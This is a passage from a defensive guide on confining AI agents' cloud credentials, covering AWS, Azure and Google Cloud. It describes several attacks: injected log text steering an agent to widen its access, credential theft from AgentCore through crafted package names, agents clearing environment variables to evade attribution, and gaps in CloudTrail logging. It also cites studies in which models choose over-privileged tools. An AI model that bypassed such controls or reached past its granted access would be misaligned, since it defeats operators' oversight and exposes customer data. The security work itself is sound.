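The condition keys are set only on requests that go through the MCP server, not on those an agent sends to AWS directly from a shell. The rule above would therefore stop an assistant from opening an export through the MCP server, but not from opening the same file with a one-line shell command.

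AWS itself says that an agent can reach the same operation through an MCP server or by calling it directly, and that the keys govern only the first path. It lists the role's permissions, permissions boundaries and service control policies as the controls for direct calls. If the role can't read the exports, neither path works. AWS also suggests removing general-purpose tools such as the shell from agents that can work through MCP servers alone. This is practical for many hosted agents but would make a coding assistant much less useful.

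An agent may not need a shell to get around a boundary. Since June, agents have been able to choose a different profile (a named set of credentials) for each command they send through the AWS MCP Server. AWS (2026) introduced this so that developers could work across accounts and roles without restarting their session. A boundary on the agent's assigned role won't restrict the agent if it can switch to the developer's administrator profile. The MCP keys still help, because AWS adds them whichever role the agent uses. To cover the shell as well, the shop has to keep powerful profiles off any machine where an agent runs.

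By default, CloudTrail doesn't record requests that come through AWS's MCP servers, because AWS classes them as data events. For example, listing buckets normally appears in the default log, but not if an agent does it through one of these servers.

In *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, Steele (2026) proposes a way to label the direct calls, based on the fact that coding agents identify themselves in the environment variables of the programs they start. Claude Code, for example, sets one that contains its session's ID. A company's sign-in system could include this information in the engineer's token, and AWS would then record it in CloudTrail. Steele reasonably assumes that agents don't usually hide, and the label would make ordinary mistakes much easier to trace. But an agent under an attacker's influence could clear the variable before asking for credentials, so the label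 is better suited to attribution than to denying access.

The order-service agent doesn't need any of this because it has its own role, and the role's name already identifies every request as the agent's, whichever path the request takes.

### Azure and Google Cloud

Azure has no direct equivalent of a permission boundary. It grants access by assigning a role to an identity at some level, such as one storage account or a whole subscription (roughly an AWS account), and everything below that level inherits the assignment. An identity's permissions are the sum of its assignments. If someone mistakenly gives the order-service agent the role for reading stored files across the subscription, the agent can read the files in every storage account there, because no limit is set on its identity.

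Azure has deny assignments, which override role assignments, but customers can create them only indirectly, through deployment stacks. These stacks manage a group of resources together and can block changes and deletions but not reads. Azure Policy, which can cover many subscriptions, controls how people configure resources. It can require encryption on a storage account, but it doesn't decide who reads the files. The most useful control on Azure is therefore a limit on who can assign roles. A company can let a team assign only certain roles, and only to certain identities, which serves much the same purpose as María's rule for Zhang.

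Google Cloud's controls are closer to those of AWS. A principal access boundary policy limits which resources a set of identities can reach, without granting any access. A condition can narrow the policy to one service account. The policy can name only projects (Google's usual containers for resources), folders (groups of projects) and organisations, so it can't name an individual bucket. Google also has deny policies, which block listed permissions across a project, folder or organisation and override any grant. They cover some of what a service control policy does, but they don't support every permission.

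| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on one identity's reads | Permission boundary, down to a single file | None | Principal access boundary policy, down to a project |
| Customer-written deny on reads across many accounts | Service or resource control policy | None | Deny policy, for supported permissions |
| Limit on the access a delegate can hand out | Required boundary on new roles | Condition on role assignments | Condition on which roles the delegate may grant |
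| Permission to run a program under another identity | `iam:PassRole` | The "assign" permission on a managed identity | `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` |

Self-escalation works in much the same way on all three clouds. A Google Cloud agent that can act as any service account can start a program under an account with more permissions than its own, just as an AWS agent that can pass any role can start one under a more powerful role.

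Google's principal access boundary can't separate resources within a project, so the shop would have to keep the order service's log and crash reports in their own project and the customer exports in another. The boundary could then confine the agent to the first project even if someone mistakenly granted it access to the exports. If all of this data were in one project, the boundary wouldn't block that access.

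## Short-lived credentials narrowed to one task

A permission boundary limits what the order-service agent can do on any day, but a single investigation usually needs less access. If orders stopped at 2:10 on 4 December, the agent needs that day's crash reports, not last month's. Suppose the order service stores its reports in daily subfolders such as `order-service/2026-12-04/`. The shop could edit the role's policy for each incident to allow only that day's subfolder, but two investigations might run at once, and sooner or later somebody would forget to change the policy back.

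AWS lets a program narrow a role's permissions when it assumes the role. The program receives temporary credentials, which are access keys that expire after a set time, and the narrower limits apply only to those credentials.

To use this, the shop can split the agent's permissions between two roles. The execution role keeps only what AgentCore needs to host the agent. A new role, `OrderServiceTask`, gets the five-action policy for investigations and the boundary that names resources, with its explicit denies on secret values and all other files in S3.

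### AssumeRole step by step

The operation that takes on a role is called AssumeRole. AWS's *AssumeRole* describes how it works:

1. A program that already has AWS credentials asks STS for the role. The role's trust policy decides whether it may have it. Within one account, a trust policy that names the caller is enough, even if the caller's own policies don't mention AssumeRole.
2. The program passes the role's ARN and a name for the session. It can also pass a duration, session policies, tags and a source identity, which is a label for whoever is behind the session.
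3. STS returns an access key ID, a secret access key, a session token and an expiry time.
4. The program signs its requests with the credentials, and AWS checks their permissions on each request.
5. After the expiry time, AWS refuses the credentials. The program has to call AssumeRole again if it hasn't finished.

In Python, a request for one incident could look like this:

```python
response = sts.assume_role(
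    RoleArn="arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/OrderServiceTask",
    RoleSessionName="incident-4127",
    SourceIdentity="incident-4127",
    Policy=json.dumps(session_policy),
    DurationSeconds=900
)
```

AWS re:Post explains that STS stores the session policies and tags inside the session token. The credentials don't work without that token, so a thief who copies them is bound by the same limits.

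These are the current limits, according to AWS:

| Setting | Limit |
|---|---|
| Duration | 15 minutes to the role's maximum, which the customer sets between 1 and 12 hours. The default is 1 hour |
| Session policy text plus the ARNs of managed policies | 2,048 characters together |
| Managed policies passed to one session | 10 |
| Session tags | 50 |
| AssumeRole and similar calls | 600 a second for each account and region, unless AWS raises it |

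A policy under 2,048 characters can still fail, because policies and tags also count towards a separate limit on the size of the token.

If a program uses one role's credentials to take on another role, the second session can last at most an hour. AWS's *Methods to assume a role* calls this role chaining. The limit applies to most hosted agents, since they start with an execution role. A request for a longer session fails instead of returning a shorter one.

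AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents. Customers can't set a role's maximum session length below an hour, so to get 15-minute sessions, the code that requests them has to specify that length each time. The maximum also doesn't apply to sessions that AWS services start, so the shop can't use it to shorten the execution-role credentials that AgentCore fetches for the agent.

An eight-hour AgentCore session would need 32 credentials of 15 minutes each, which STS can easily supply. For agents whose code the customer controls, AWS suggests requesting new credentials for every tool call. An agent that makes thousands of calls in seconds might then use up the STS request quota, and other programs in the account would get errors when they requested credentials.

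### Who requests the session

The model must not set the limits on its own access. If the agent had a tool that accepted a role name and a policy, an instruction in a log could lead it to request a wider session. Ordinary code should therefore request the session, with the role and the form of the policy fixed, and should take the incident's date from the shop's incident record rather than from the model.

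Where that code runs also matters. In AWS's design, the agent's program calls AssumeRole with its execution role, which AWS calls the "trust anchor". This works while an attacker can influence only the model's choice of tools. But any code running in the agent's virtual machine can get the execution role's credentials, call AssumeRole without a session policy, and gain every permission `OrderServiceTask` allows. IAM has no condition that requires a session policy.

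Removing `sts:AssumeRole` from the execution role's policy may not prevent it from assuming another role, because a trust policy that names the execution role can be enough to allow it. The execution role's name has to be removed from that trust policy.

It is safer to issue credentials from a small function that runs outside the agent's machine. The task role trusts only this function's role. When an engineer or an alarm starts an investigation, the function looks up the incident, requests a session for the day of the incident, and passes the credentials to the agent's program, which keeps them out of the model's context. When the credentials expire, the program requests new ones, and the function checks that the incident is still open. Injected code could also call the function, but it would get the same narrow session.

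The separate function is one more component to maintain, but an agent with a shell needs it. The order-service agent has no shell, so if it also has no other way to run code on its own machine, calling AssumeRole from the agent's program is probably good enough.

Developers usually can't add session policies to the calls an off-the-shelf coding assistant makes. They can instead give the assistant a narrow role before it starts, or modify an MCP server they run themselves to attach a session policy to each call.

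### AWS's ReadOnlyAccess sample

A code sample in the same 2026 AWS post assumes a role called `AgentDataRole` for an hour and attaches ReadOnlyAccess as the session policy. Like a permissions boundary, a session policy can only restrict permissions, so the session can do only what both the role and ReadOnlyAccess allow.

How much this narrows the session depends on the role:

| What the role allows | Session with ReadOnlyAccess | Session with a policy for one incident |
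|---|---|---|
| Everything in S3 and DynamoDB | Reads every file and table, changes nothing | That day's crash reports |
| ReadOnlyAccess | No change | Metrics, the order service's log, that day's crash reports |
| The order-service agent's five actions | No change | The same five, with crash reports limited to that day |

The sample is useful for a role that has write access. During such a session, the agent in AWS's storage-cost analysis example couldn't delete production data, however it reasoned. It also couldn't retrieve values from Secrets Manager, even if the role allowed it, because ReadOnlyAccess leaves out `GetSecretValue`.

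Using ReadOnlyAccess as a session policy does little to limit what an agent can read. If the role can open customer exports, the session normally can too. It can't open exports or crash reports encrypted with a customer-managed key, because ReadOnlyAccess doesn't include `kms:Decrypt`.

The sample is also convenient because a managed policy counts towards the size limit only by the length of its ARN, which for ReadOnlyAccess is 38 characters. AWS says in the post that customers can write session policies for particular buckets or tables, but it doesn't include an example. A developer who copies the code gets a session that can read whatever the role can.

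### A session policy for one incident

For the incident on 4 December, the issuing function could pass this instead:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["cloudwatch:ListMetrics", "cloudwatch:GetMetricData"],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "logs:FilterLogEvents",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-1:111122223333:log-group:/shop/order-service"
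    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-diagnostics",
      "Condition": { "StringLike": { "s3:prefix": "order-service/2026-12-04/*" } }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-diagnostics/order-service/2026-12-04/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

Without spaces, it has about 540 characters, roughly a quarter of the limit. It omits the role's conditions on region and encrypted connections because the role's policy still applies.

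IAM can't limit `FilterLogEvents` to certain hours, so the log statement covers the whole log group and the agent could still search November's orders. The shop can only prevent that by keeping logs for a shorter time or storing each period in its own log group.

Adding ReadOnlyAccess to the same request would undo the narrowing. Like identity policies, session policies together permit whatever any one of them allows, so the session could again read everything the role can. A bucket policy that grants access to the session's own ARN also bypasses the session policy, as it does a permissions boundary.

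### Session tags

If the issuing function has a bug and leaves the session policy out, the request succeeds and the session has all the role's permissions. Session tags can make that mistake harmless. The role's own policy can refer to a tag in place of the date:

```json
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-diagnostics/order-service/${aws:PrincipalTag/IncidentDay}/*"
```

AWS fills in the value of the session's `IncidentDay` tag when it checks a request. A session without the tag can't open any crash reports, so the missing tag shows up as a failed investigation. The condition on listing files needs the same change.

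Session tags are only as trustworthy as the program that requests the session, because that program chooses their values. AWS notes this about MCP servers that customers run themselves, where the customer has to trust that nobody has modified the server's code.

Session tags can also weaken other rules, because a session tag overrides a role tag with the same key. The shop might have a service control policy that denies the customer exports to every role tagged `Usage` = `Agent`. A program that could pass any tag could start a session with `Usage` set to something else, and the policy would no longer match. Passing tags requires the `sts:TagSession` permission, which the shop should allow only for the `IncidentDay` tag.

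### How much can leave in 15 minutes

Short-lived credentials protect most when a leak is found late. If a crash report contains a permanent access key, anyone who opens the report months later can use it, but a 15-minute credential will have expired by the time most people read the report.

Expiry gives much less protection against a program that is already running. Assume a thief can copy 50 megabytes a second, which is an assumption about an ordinary fast connection and not a measured figure. Then:

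```
15 minutes:  50 MB/s ×   900 s =  45 GB
 1 hour:     50 MB/s × 3,600 s = 180 GB
```

An export of 2 million customer records at one kilobyte each is 2 GB, which takes 40 seconds to copy at 50 MB per second. A payroll table for 500 people would probably fit in the response to one request. Cutting the session from an hour to 15 minutes wouldn't prevent the theft of either, although it could limit how much of a very large archive an attacker could copy.

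Narrowing a session's permissions limits what a thief can take, however fast the thief acts. If the credentials can read only one day's crash reports and part of a log, the thief can take no more than that, whether the session lasts 15 minutes or 12 hours.

Expiry doesn't stop an attacker who still controls the agent, because the agent's program gets new credentials whenever the old ones expire, and the attacker can use those. Expiry also doesn't recover files that someone has already copied.

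### BeyondTrust's September finding

In September 2026, BeyondTrust, which had earlier found the DNS leak in Code Interpreter, described another way to reach an agent's credentials. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* that the weakness was in AgentCore's Python toolkit for developers, which has a helper that installs extra packages in Code Interpreter. A specially written package name could make the interpreter run an attacker's commands, which could then read the temporary credentials of the interpreter's role.

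Three things had to be true at once:

- text that an attacker could influence reached the helper
- the developer used an affected version of the toolkit
- the customer had given the interpreter an execution role

The text could come from a user, from a document the agent processed, or from a list of required packages in somebody else's code. BeyondTrust said the sandbox's isolation held. The attacker's commands ran inside the sandbox, where the role's credentials were available.

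AWS needed two attempts to fix the problem. It released the first fix in April, according to Smith's *A Package Name Was All It Took* (2026). Sergio Garcia, a researcher at BeyondTrust, got around that fix, and AWS released a second in July, in version 1.18.1. AWS published a separate notice for each flaw, *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) in June and *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) in July. In the July notice, AWS tells customers who can't upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated text to the helper. AWS also says that applications that have to accept package names at run time should first check them against the strict naming rules of PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

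Upgrading removes these flaws, but there are other ways to get the same credentials. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes a single AWS permission, `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand`, that lets its holder run commands inside a hosted agent's virtual machine and read the execution role's credentials. The request never reaches the model, so the model's training and guardrails can't block it. Any policy that allows `bedrock-agentcore:*` includes this permission, as does the AWS managed policy BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess. An engineer with that policy can in effect use the role of any agent that accepts such calls.

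BeyondTrust's simplest recommendation is to create a code interpreter without a role when its code doesn't need AWS. The order-service agent can pass error counts to its interpreter as plain numbers and get a chart back, so the interpreter needs no role. An attacker who got into it would find no credentials to read. The agent's own runtime does need a role, so the shop should leave only hosting permissions on it.

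### Tying credentials to a network

In the AgentCorruption attack, Zenity's researchers copied an agent's credentials and used them on their own computer. A policy can refuse that by checking where each request comes from. AWS recommends the condition `aws:SourceVpc` for this. If the agent runs in the shop's VPC and reaches AWS through VPC endpoints, the task role's boundary can include:

```json
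{
  "Sid": "OnlyFromShopNetwork",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["s3:*", "logs:*", "cloudwatch:*"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": { "aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0abc1234def567890" }
  }
}
```

A request from an outside computer doesn't carry a VPC identifier. IAM treats "not equals" as true when the value is missing, so the deny applies.

The deny statement belongs on the task role because AgentCore uses the execution role for some of its own work, such as downloading the agent's container image, and those requests may not come through the shop's network. Every service the agent needs must also have a VPC endpoint, or the statement will block the agent's requests to that service.

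The condition doesn't stop an attacker who runs code in the agent's virtual machine, because those requests come from the right network. The attacker can then pass the data out through the agent's answers or any other open route. But the attacker has to keep control of the agent throughout the theft, so the shop can stop the theft by shutting down the agent.

Time conditions can also shorten a session below AWS's 15-minute minimum. The issuing function could add a condition on `aws:CurrentTime` to every statement in the session policy, so that the policy allows nothing after five minutes. This would suit a single bulk read better than an investigation in which the model takes time to reason between calls.

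### Revoking a live session

AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that AWS can't revoke temporary credentials after issuing them. But AWS checks their permissions on every request, so a customer can make the credentials useless by changing the role's permissions.

AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button in the AWS console for revoking a role's temporary credentials. The button attaches a policy to the role that denies everything to sessions that began before someone pressed it or within about 30 seconds afterward, which allows time for the policy to propagate. Sessions that begin later work normally.

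The deny affects every session of the role, including any other investigation in progress. To stop a single session, the shop can write a deny that names it. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives several ways to do this. The source identity is the most dependable because nobody can change it after the session starts and it carries over when one role assumes another. If the source identity is `incident-4127`, one short statement ends only that investigation.

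The shop should stop the agent before revoking its sessions. If it revokes them while the attacker still controls the agent, the agent's program gets new credentials and the attacker has them within a minute. The shop should also revoke the sessions of both roles, because denying the execution role's old sessions doesn't end a task role session that somebody obtained through one of them.

Revoking a credential is slow compared with copying data. Somebody has to notice the theft first, and AWS warns that a policy change can take a few minutes to apply. The thief would already have the 2 GB export, but revoking the credential could still protect whatever they hadn't reached.

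### Alerts on use from elsewhere

Credentials that belong to one agent should be used from only one place, so their use anywhere else is a clear warning. GuardDuty has alerts for when credentials that AWS issued to a virtual server are used from another location. The shop should test whether these alerts also cover AgentCore or a session from its own issuing function before relying on them.

A team can build its own alert from CloudTrail, which records the address each request came from. The alert is simpler if a network condition already refuses requests from outside the VPC. The agent never sends requests from outside, so a refusal for that reason means somebody has probably copied its credentials. The alert covers attempts to open files in S3 only if data-event logging is on.

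An address doesn't help when the attacker works from inside the agent's machine. Mascellino reports BeyondTrust's warning that such activity can look like the application's normal work. BeyondTrust recommends looking for commands that request credentials from the metadata service. For each hosted agent, AWS creates a log that contains commands submitted from outside. A code interpreter has no such log until the customer sets one up, and for custom browsers, AWS offers only usage records that don't show what happened in the session.

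### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud can narrow a token in a similar way, but only for Cloud Storage, its equivalent of S3. Trusted code exchanges a service account's access token for a downscoped one, attaching a list of up to ten rules called a Credential Access Boundary. Each rule names a bucket and the most the token can do there, and a condition can restrict the rule to files whose names begin with certain text. The shop could therefore limit the order-service agent's token to one day's crash reports. To read logs and metrics, the agent would need a separate token, which the shop would have to limit through the service account's roles.

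When a program requests a token for an Azure managed identity, it can specify only which service the token is for, such as storage. It can't attach a policy, so the token gives access to everything the identity's role assignments allow in that service. Azure also caches these tokens for about 24 hours, and a program can't force an early refresh. If an identity gets its access through a group, removing it from the group may not take effect for many hours.

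For files, Azure has a narrower option. Trusted code can create a signed link, called a user delegation SAS, that allows reading one file or container until a set time. In accounts with true folders, the link can cover a single folder. It also works by intersection, so it can't exceed the permissions of the identity behind it.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow one session to one folder | Yes | Yes, in Cloud Storage | With a signed link, in storage accounts that have folders |
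| Narrow one session's access to logs | To a log group | No | No |
| Usual lifetime | 1 hour, or 15 minutes on request | 1 hour | Up to about 24 hours for the identity's token |

An organization using Azure can't narrow a broad identity for one investigation, so it would rely more on separate identities with few role assignments each.

### Six requests

Suppose the order-service agent is using a session of `OrderServiceTask` to investigate the 4 December incident. The role has its five-action policy, the boundary contains the explicit denies and the network condition, and the issuing function has attached the session policy above.

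| Request | Result | What decides it | If that control were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the order service's log | Allowed | The identity policy, boundary and session policy all allow it, and it comes from the shop's network | The role's identity policy has to grant it, or the search fails |
| Open a customer export | Refused | The boundary's deny on other files | The identity policy and session policy still don't allow it |
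| Read the database password | Refused | The boundary's deny on secret values | The identity policy and session policy still don't allow it, and the key policy keeps the agent out |
| Attach a policy to its own role | Refused | The identity policy, which has no IAM actions | The boundary and session policy don't allow it either |
| Open a crash report from 27 November | Refused | The session policy | The agent reads the report |
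| Open a crash report from 4 December, using copied credentials on an outside computer | Refused | The network condition | The thief reads the report until the credentials expire or the shop revokes them |

The export, the password and the role each have several controls protecting them, so one mistake doesn't expose any of them. If an engineer attaches ReadOnlyAccess to the role during the incident, all six results stay the same.

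The last two requests are each blocked by a single control, and neither control appears in the role's identity policy. A change to the issuing function could drop the session policy, and somebody could remove the network condition to get the agent working on a new network. After any such change, the shop should check that both requests are still denied by trying to open an older report with a new session and to use a test session from a laptop outside the VPC.

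## Agents whose tasks cannot be listed in advance

All of these controls rely on the shop knowing in advance which log and which folder an investigation needs. Suppose orders stop at 2:10 again, but this time the order service's log shows only that its calls to the payment service are timing out. The agent can read metrics for the whole region, so it can see that the payment service is failing too, but not why. The cause is an expired certificate, which is recorded in one line of the payment service's log. When the agent tries to search that log, AWS denies the request.

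The order-service agent can stop there and tell the engineer which log to read, which is a decent result. But a general-purpose agent that has to investigate, say, 300 services finds out what access it needs only as it works. It would fail at most of its tasks with a role as narrow as the order-service agent's, and a role wide enough for all of them would be close to ReadOnlyAccess again.

The strongest objection to fixed, narrow policies is that some agents' tasks cannot be listed in advance. The right policy depends on the task, and Christodorescu and colleagues add that people often describe tasks incompletely. If the task then changes, it is safest to clear the agent's context and work out its permissions again, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the agent keeps its context, text from an outsider may influence which permissions it gets next.

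### Approval by a person

AWS recommends temporary elevated access, also called just-in-time access, for people who occasionally need extra permissions. One person requests access for a set period, another confirms the need, and the access ends when the period is over. AWS's open-source tool *Temporary elevated access management (TEAM)* handles such requests from staff. For agents, AWS suggests using either IAM Identity Center (its sign-in service) or a Lambda function that the customer writes.

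The shop could create a role called `PaymentsLogReader` that can search only the payment service's log. (Adding the log to `OrderServiceTask` wouldn't work, because that role's boundary doesn't include it.) When the agent asks for the log, the issuing function messages the on-call engineer. If the engineer agrees, the function gives the agent's program a 15-minute session in the new role, without anyone having to edit a policy.

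This requires an engineer who is awake and able to judge the request. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or fails. It also recommends showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning, but a note in a failed order could have shaped that reasoning. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) argues that the explanation should instead come from facts held by the issuing system. For the shop, those would be the incident number and the name of the log group.

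### Approval fatigue

People who get many approval requests stop reading them. In manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that the people approving them are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated approver, which is itself a language model, blocked 89% of the same commands.

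Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated approver the default. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that doesn't easily explain why they got worse as the session went on.

Users review some decisions more carefully than others. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Users are therefore more likely to consider a request carefully when an agent asks for one log for one incident than when it asks before every search.

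AWS also wants fewer, more important approvals. Its baseline lets read-only operations proceed without approval and reserves the strictest review for actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. This rule is wrong for the shop's agents, because opening a customer export is a read-only operation. The shop should base its approval requirements on the data each request would expose.

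### Elevation by a fixed rule

The issuing function could also decide without human approval. For example, it could issue a `PaymentsLogReader` session whenever an order-service incident is open and the payment service's error rate is above a set level. This works at any hour, and no text in a log can make the function grant an exception.

However, the rules cover only the causes their writer thought of. If orders had stopped because of a fault in the warehouse system, the agent would be stuck again. An attacker may also be able to trigger a rule, for example by placing orders that fail at payment to push up the payment service's error rate. The shop should therefore assume that a manipulated agent can get everything the rules can grant, and leave the customer exports out of the rules.

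*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends separating the credential that proves which agent is asking from the one that lets it act, so that the permanent credential doesn't give access to everything. The shop's issuing function already works this way. The paper also points out that cloud services have no common way to express a purpose, such as "find out why payments fail". IAM can therefore compare names, tags and times but not purposes, and the shop can't fix this alone.

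### Permissions derived from the request

Another approach is to infer the permissions from the user's request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this on 600 written tasks for a fictional company with six departments. A small language model read each task and predicted which of 15 permissions it needed. Fixed limits for each department then restricted which of those permissions could be granted.

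Noyan measured the share of permissions these steps removed from an agent that started with all 15, counting riskier permissions up to three times. The department limits alone removed 27.9%, and adding the model raised this to 84.4%. But the second figure includes permissions that the tasks needed. Of the 100 test tasks, 21 lacked at least one required permission, more than double the 10% limit Noyan had set beforehand for practical use. The permission the model most often granted unnecessarily was to read databases. Noyan also warns that an attacker who can alter the task description can make the model grant too many permissions.

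The method helps most when the request mentions what the agent will need. The question "Why did orders stop at 2:10?" doesn't mention payments, so even a system that interpreted it perfectly wouldn't grant access to the payment service's log.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which authorises the specific operations a request implies instead of the broad account permissions that apps usually get. PAuth suits a specific instruction, such as paying a particular invoice, better than an open-ended question.

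There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30 to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's business services, had several minimal grants that allowed different operations. For Google the figure was 3.2%. The shop's agent could similarly learn about the expired certificate by reading either the payment service's log or the certificate's own settings. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to decide which data to expose.

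### The 544-scenario study

An agent with several permissions to choose from may not choose the narrowest. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each gave the agent a task, three ordinary tools and three tools with more power than the task required. Any of the six could complete the task, but the ordinary tools could fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions. The paper counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

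Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Errors made agents much more likely to choose powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Infrastructure tasks, the closest to the order-service agent's work, had some of the highest rates, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

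Telling the models to prefer the least privilege helped, but less so once tools had started to fail. Further training on similar scenarios worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's over-privileged choices to 27.0%. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably improve how models chose privileges. It made another Qwen model far more likely to refuse harmful requests, but that model's over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

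The tools were simulated and every one was sufficient, so the conditions were simpler than in real work. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation that included two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and still found substantial over-privilege.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues cite that study as a reason to show agents what each permission costs. In their proposal, elastic least privilege, an agent holds little by default and borrows more from a credential issuer that runs outside the model:

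1. The owner sets a baseline, which the agent always holds for free, and an envelope, which is the most it can borrow.
2. The agent asks for one more permission. The issuer refuses anything outside the envelope.
3. The issuer checks a ceiling of forbidden combinations. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. A session keeps each of these properties even after the permission ends, because the agent has already read the data.
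4. The issuer calculates what the agent's borrowed permissions would now cost per minute.
5. If the agent's budget can cover that cost for a set time, the issuer grants the permission. Otherwise it asks the owner.
6. The permission ends when its lease expires, the agent gives it back, or the budget runs out. The budget refills at a steady rate.

The cost in step 4 is:

```
cost per minute = s × (sum of h × w over all borrowed permissions)
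s = 1 / (1 − share of a forbidden combination already present)
```

Here `w` is the permission's power. The researchers suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. `h` starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made many recent requests. `s` is 1.5 when one of the three forbidden properties is present and 3 when two are. The issuer always refuses the third.

The paper's evaluation is a short simulation of a coding agent, with settings chosen to illustrate the idea, and Parkinson and colleagues say none of it is an empirical result. An agent that borrowed read access first, and write access only when it was ready to make the change, used 93 units. Asking for both at the start would have used 240. In another run, a planted instruction made the agent collect private code. It held eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before the budget ran out, but the ceiling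 stopped it from publishing anything.

The budget would do little to protect the shop. The order service's log contains both untrusted text and customers' details, so `s` is already 3, and borrowing the payment service's log would use 3 units a minute. In the simulation, the budget refills at 5 units a minute, so the agent could keep the log open without the budget falling. The researchers acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds, and their power scores deliberately leave out how confidential the data is. For an agent that mainly reads, nearly all the protection comes from the envelope and the ceiling. Both work only if every route to the data passes through the issuer, which is difficult to ensure when tools hold their own credentials.

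Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested one part of the idea, which is whether agents respond to visible costs. They ran the 544 scenarios on eight models and added a privilege level and a cost to each tool's description. They enforced nothing. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, where the labels had the largest effect:

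| What the model saw | Used a powerful tool too early | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to prefer least privilege | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

With the labels alone, the model mostly tried the ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one anyway. Labels giving each tool's response time didn't help any model, so the information about privilege had some effect. But even with both aids, this model finished barely half the scenarios without a powerful tool. A role that doesn't permit the powerful option can protect the shop better.

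### When one agent delegates to another

A general-purpose agent may hand part of an investigation to a sub-agent. The sub-agent should get only the access its task needs, and no more than the first agent has. If it has to search the payment service's log, for example, it doesn't need the crash reports. If it starts a third agent, that agent's access should be no broader than the sub-agent's.

AWS lets a principal assume a role with broader permissions than its own, so the function that issues credentials has to narrow each session, for instance with a session policy.

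Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compared the defaults of four widely used systems (three frameworks for building agents and MCP's authorisation specification) against eight requirements. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed the July 2026 version of the MCP specification.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
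|---|---|---|
| Trace every grant back to a person | No | Partly |
| Only narrow authority at each hand-off | No | No |
| Tie credentials to one program | No | Partly |
| Issue short-lived credentials | No | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Partly |
| Make revocations take effect everywhere quickly | No | Partly |
| Keep a complete record that nobody can quietly alter | No | No |
| Enforce permissions outside the model | No | Partly |

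The three frameworks are not presented as authorisation systems, and developers can add these controls themselves. The MCP results are less certain, because another table in the paper has different ratings for MCP on replacing keys, revocation and records. Both tables show that MCP doesn't narrow authority at each hand-off.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that issues a narrower token at each hand-off and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when it received the first agent's credential. That difference largely follows from the design, and the simulations did not use a live model. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. The timing result is more useful, since each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so speed is no reason to leave the checks out.

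Narrowing a sub-agent's access doesn't hide its findings from the agent that started it. If the sub-agent quotes lines from the payment service's log in its answer, the first agent has them too. The first agent may also pass a planted instruction to the sub-agent. Anthropic found that such an instruction looks like a legitimate user request to the sub-agent, so Anthropic's automated approver checks the task before the hand-off.

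### Approvals that go stale

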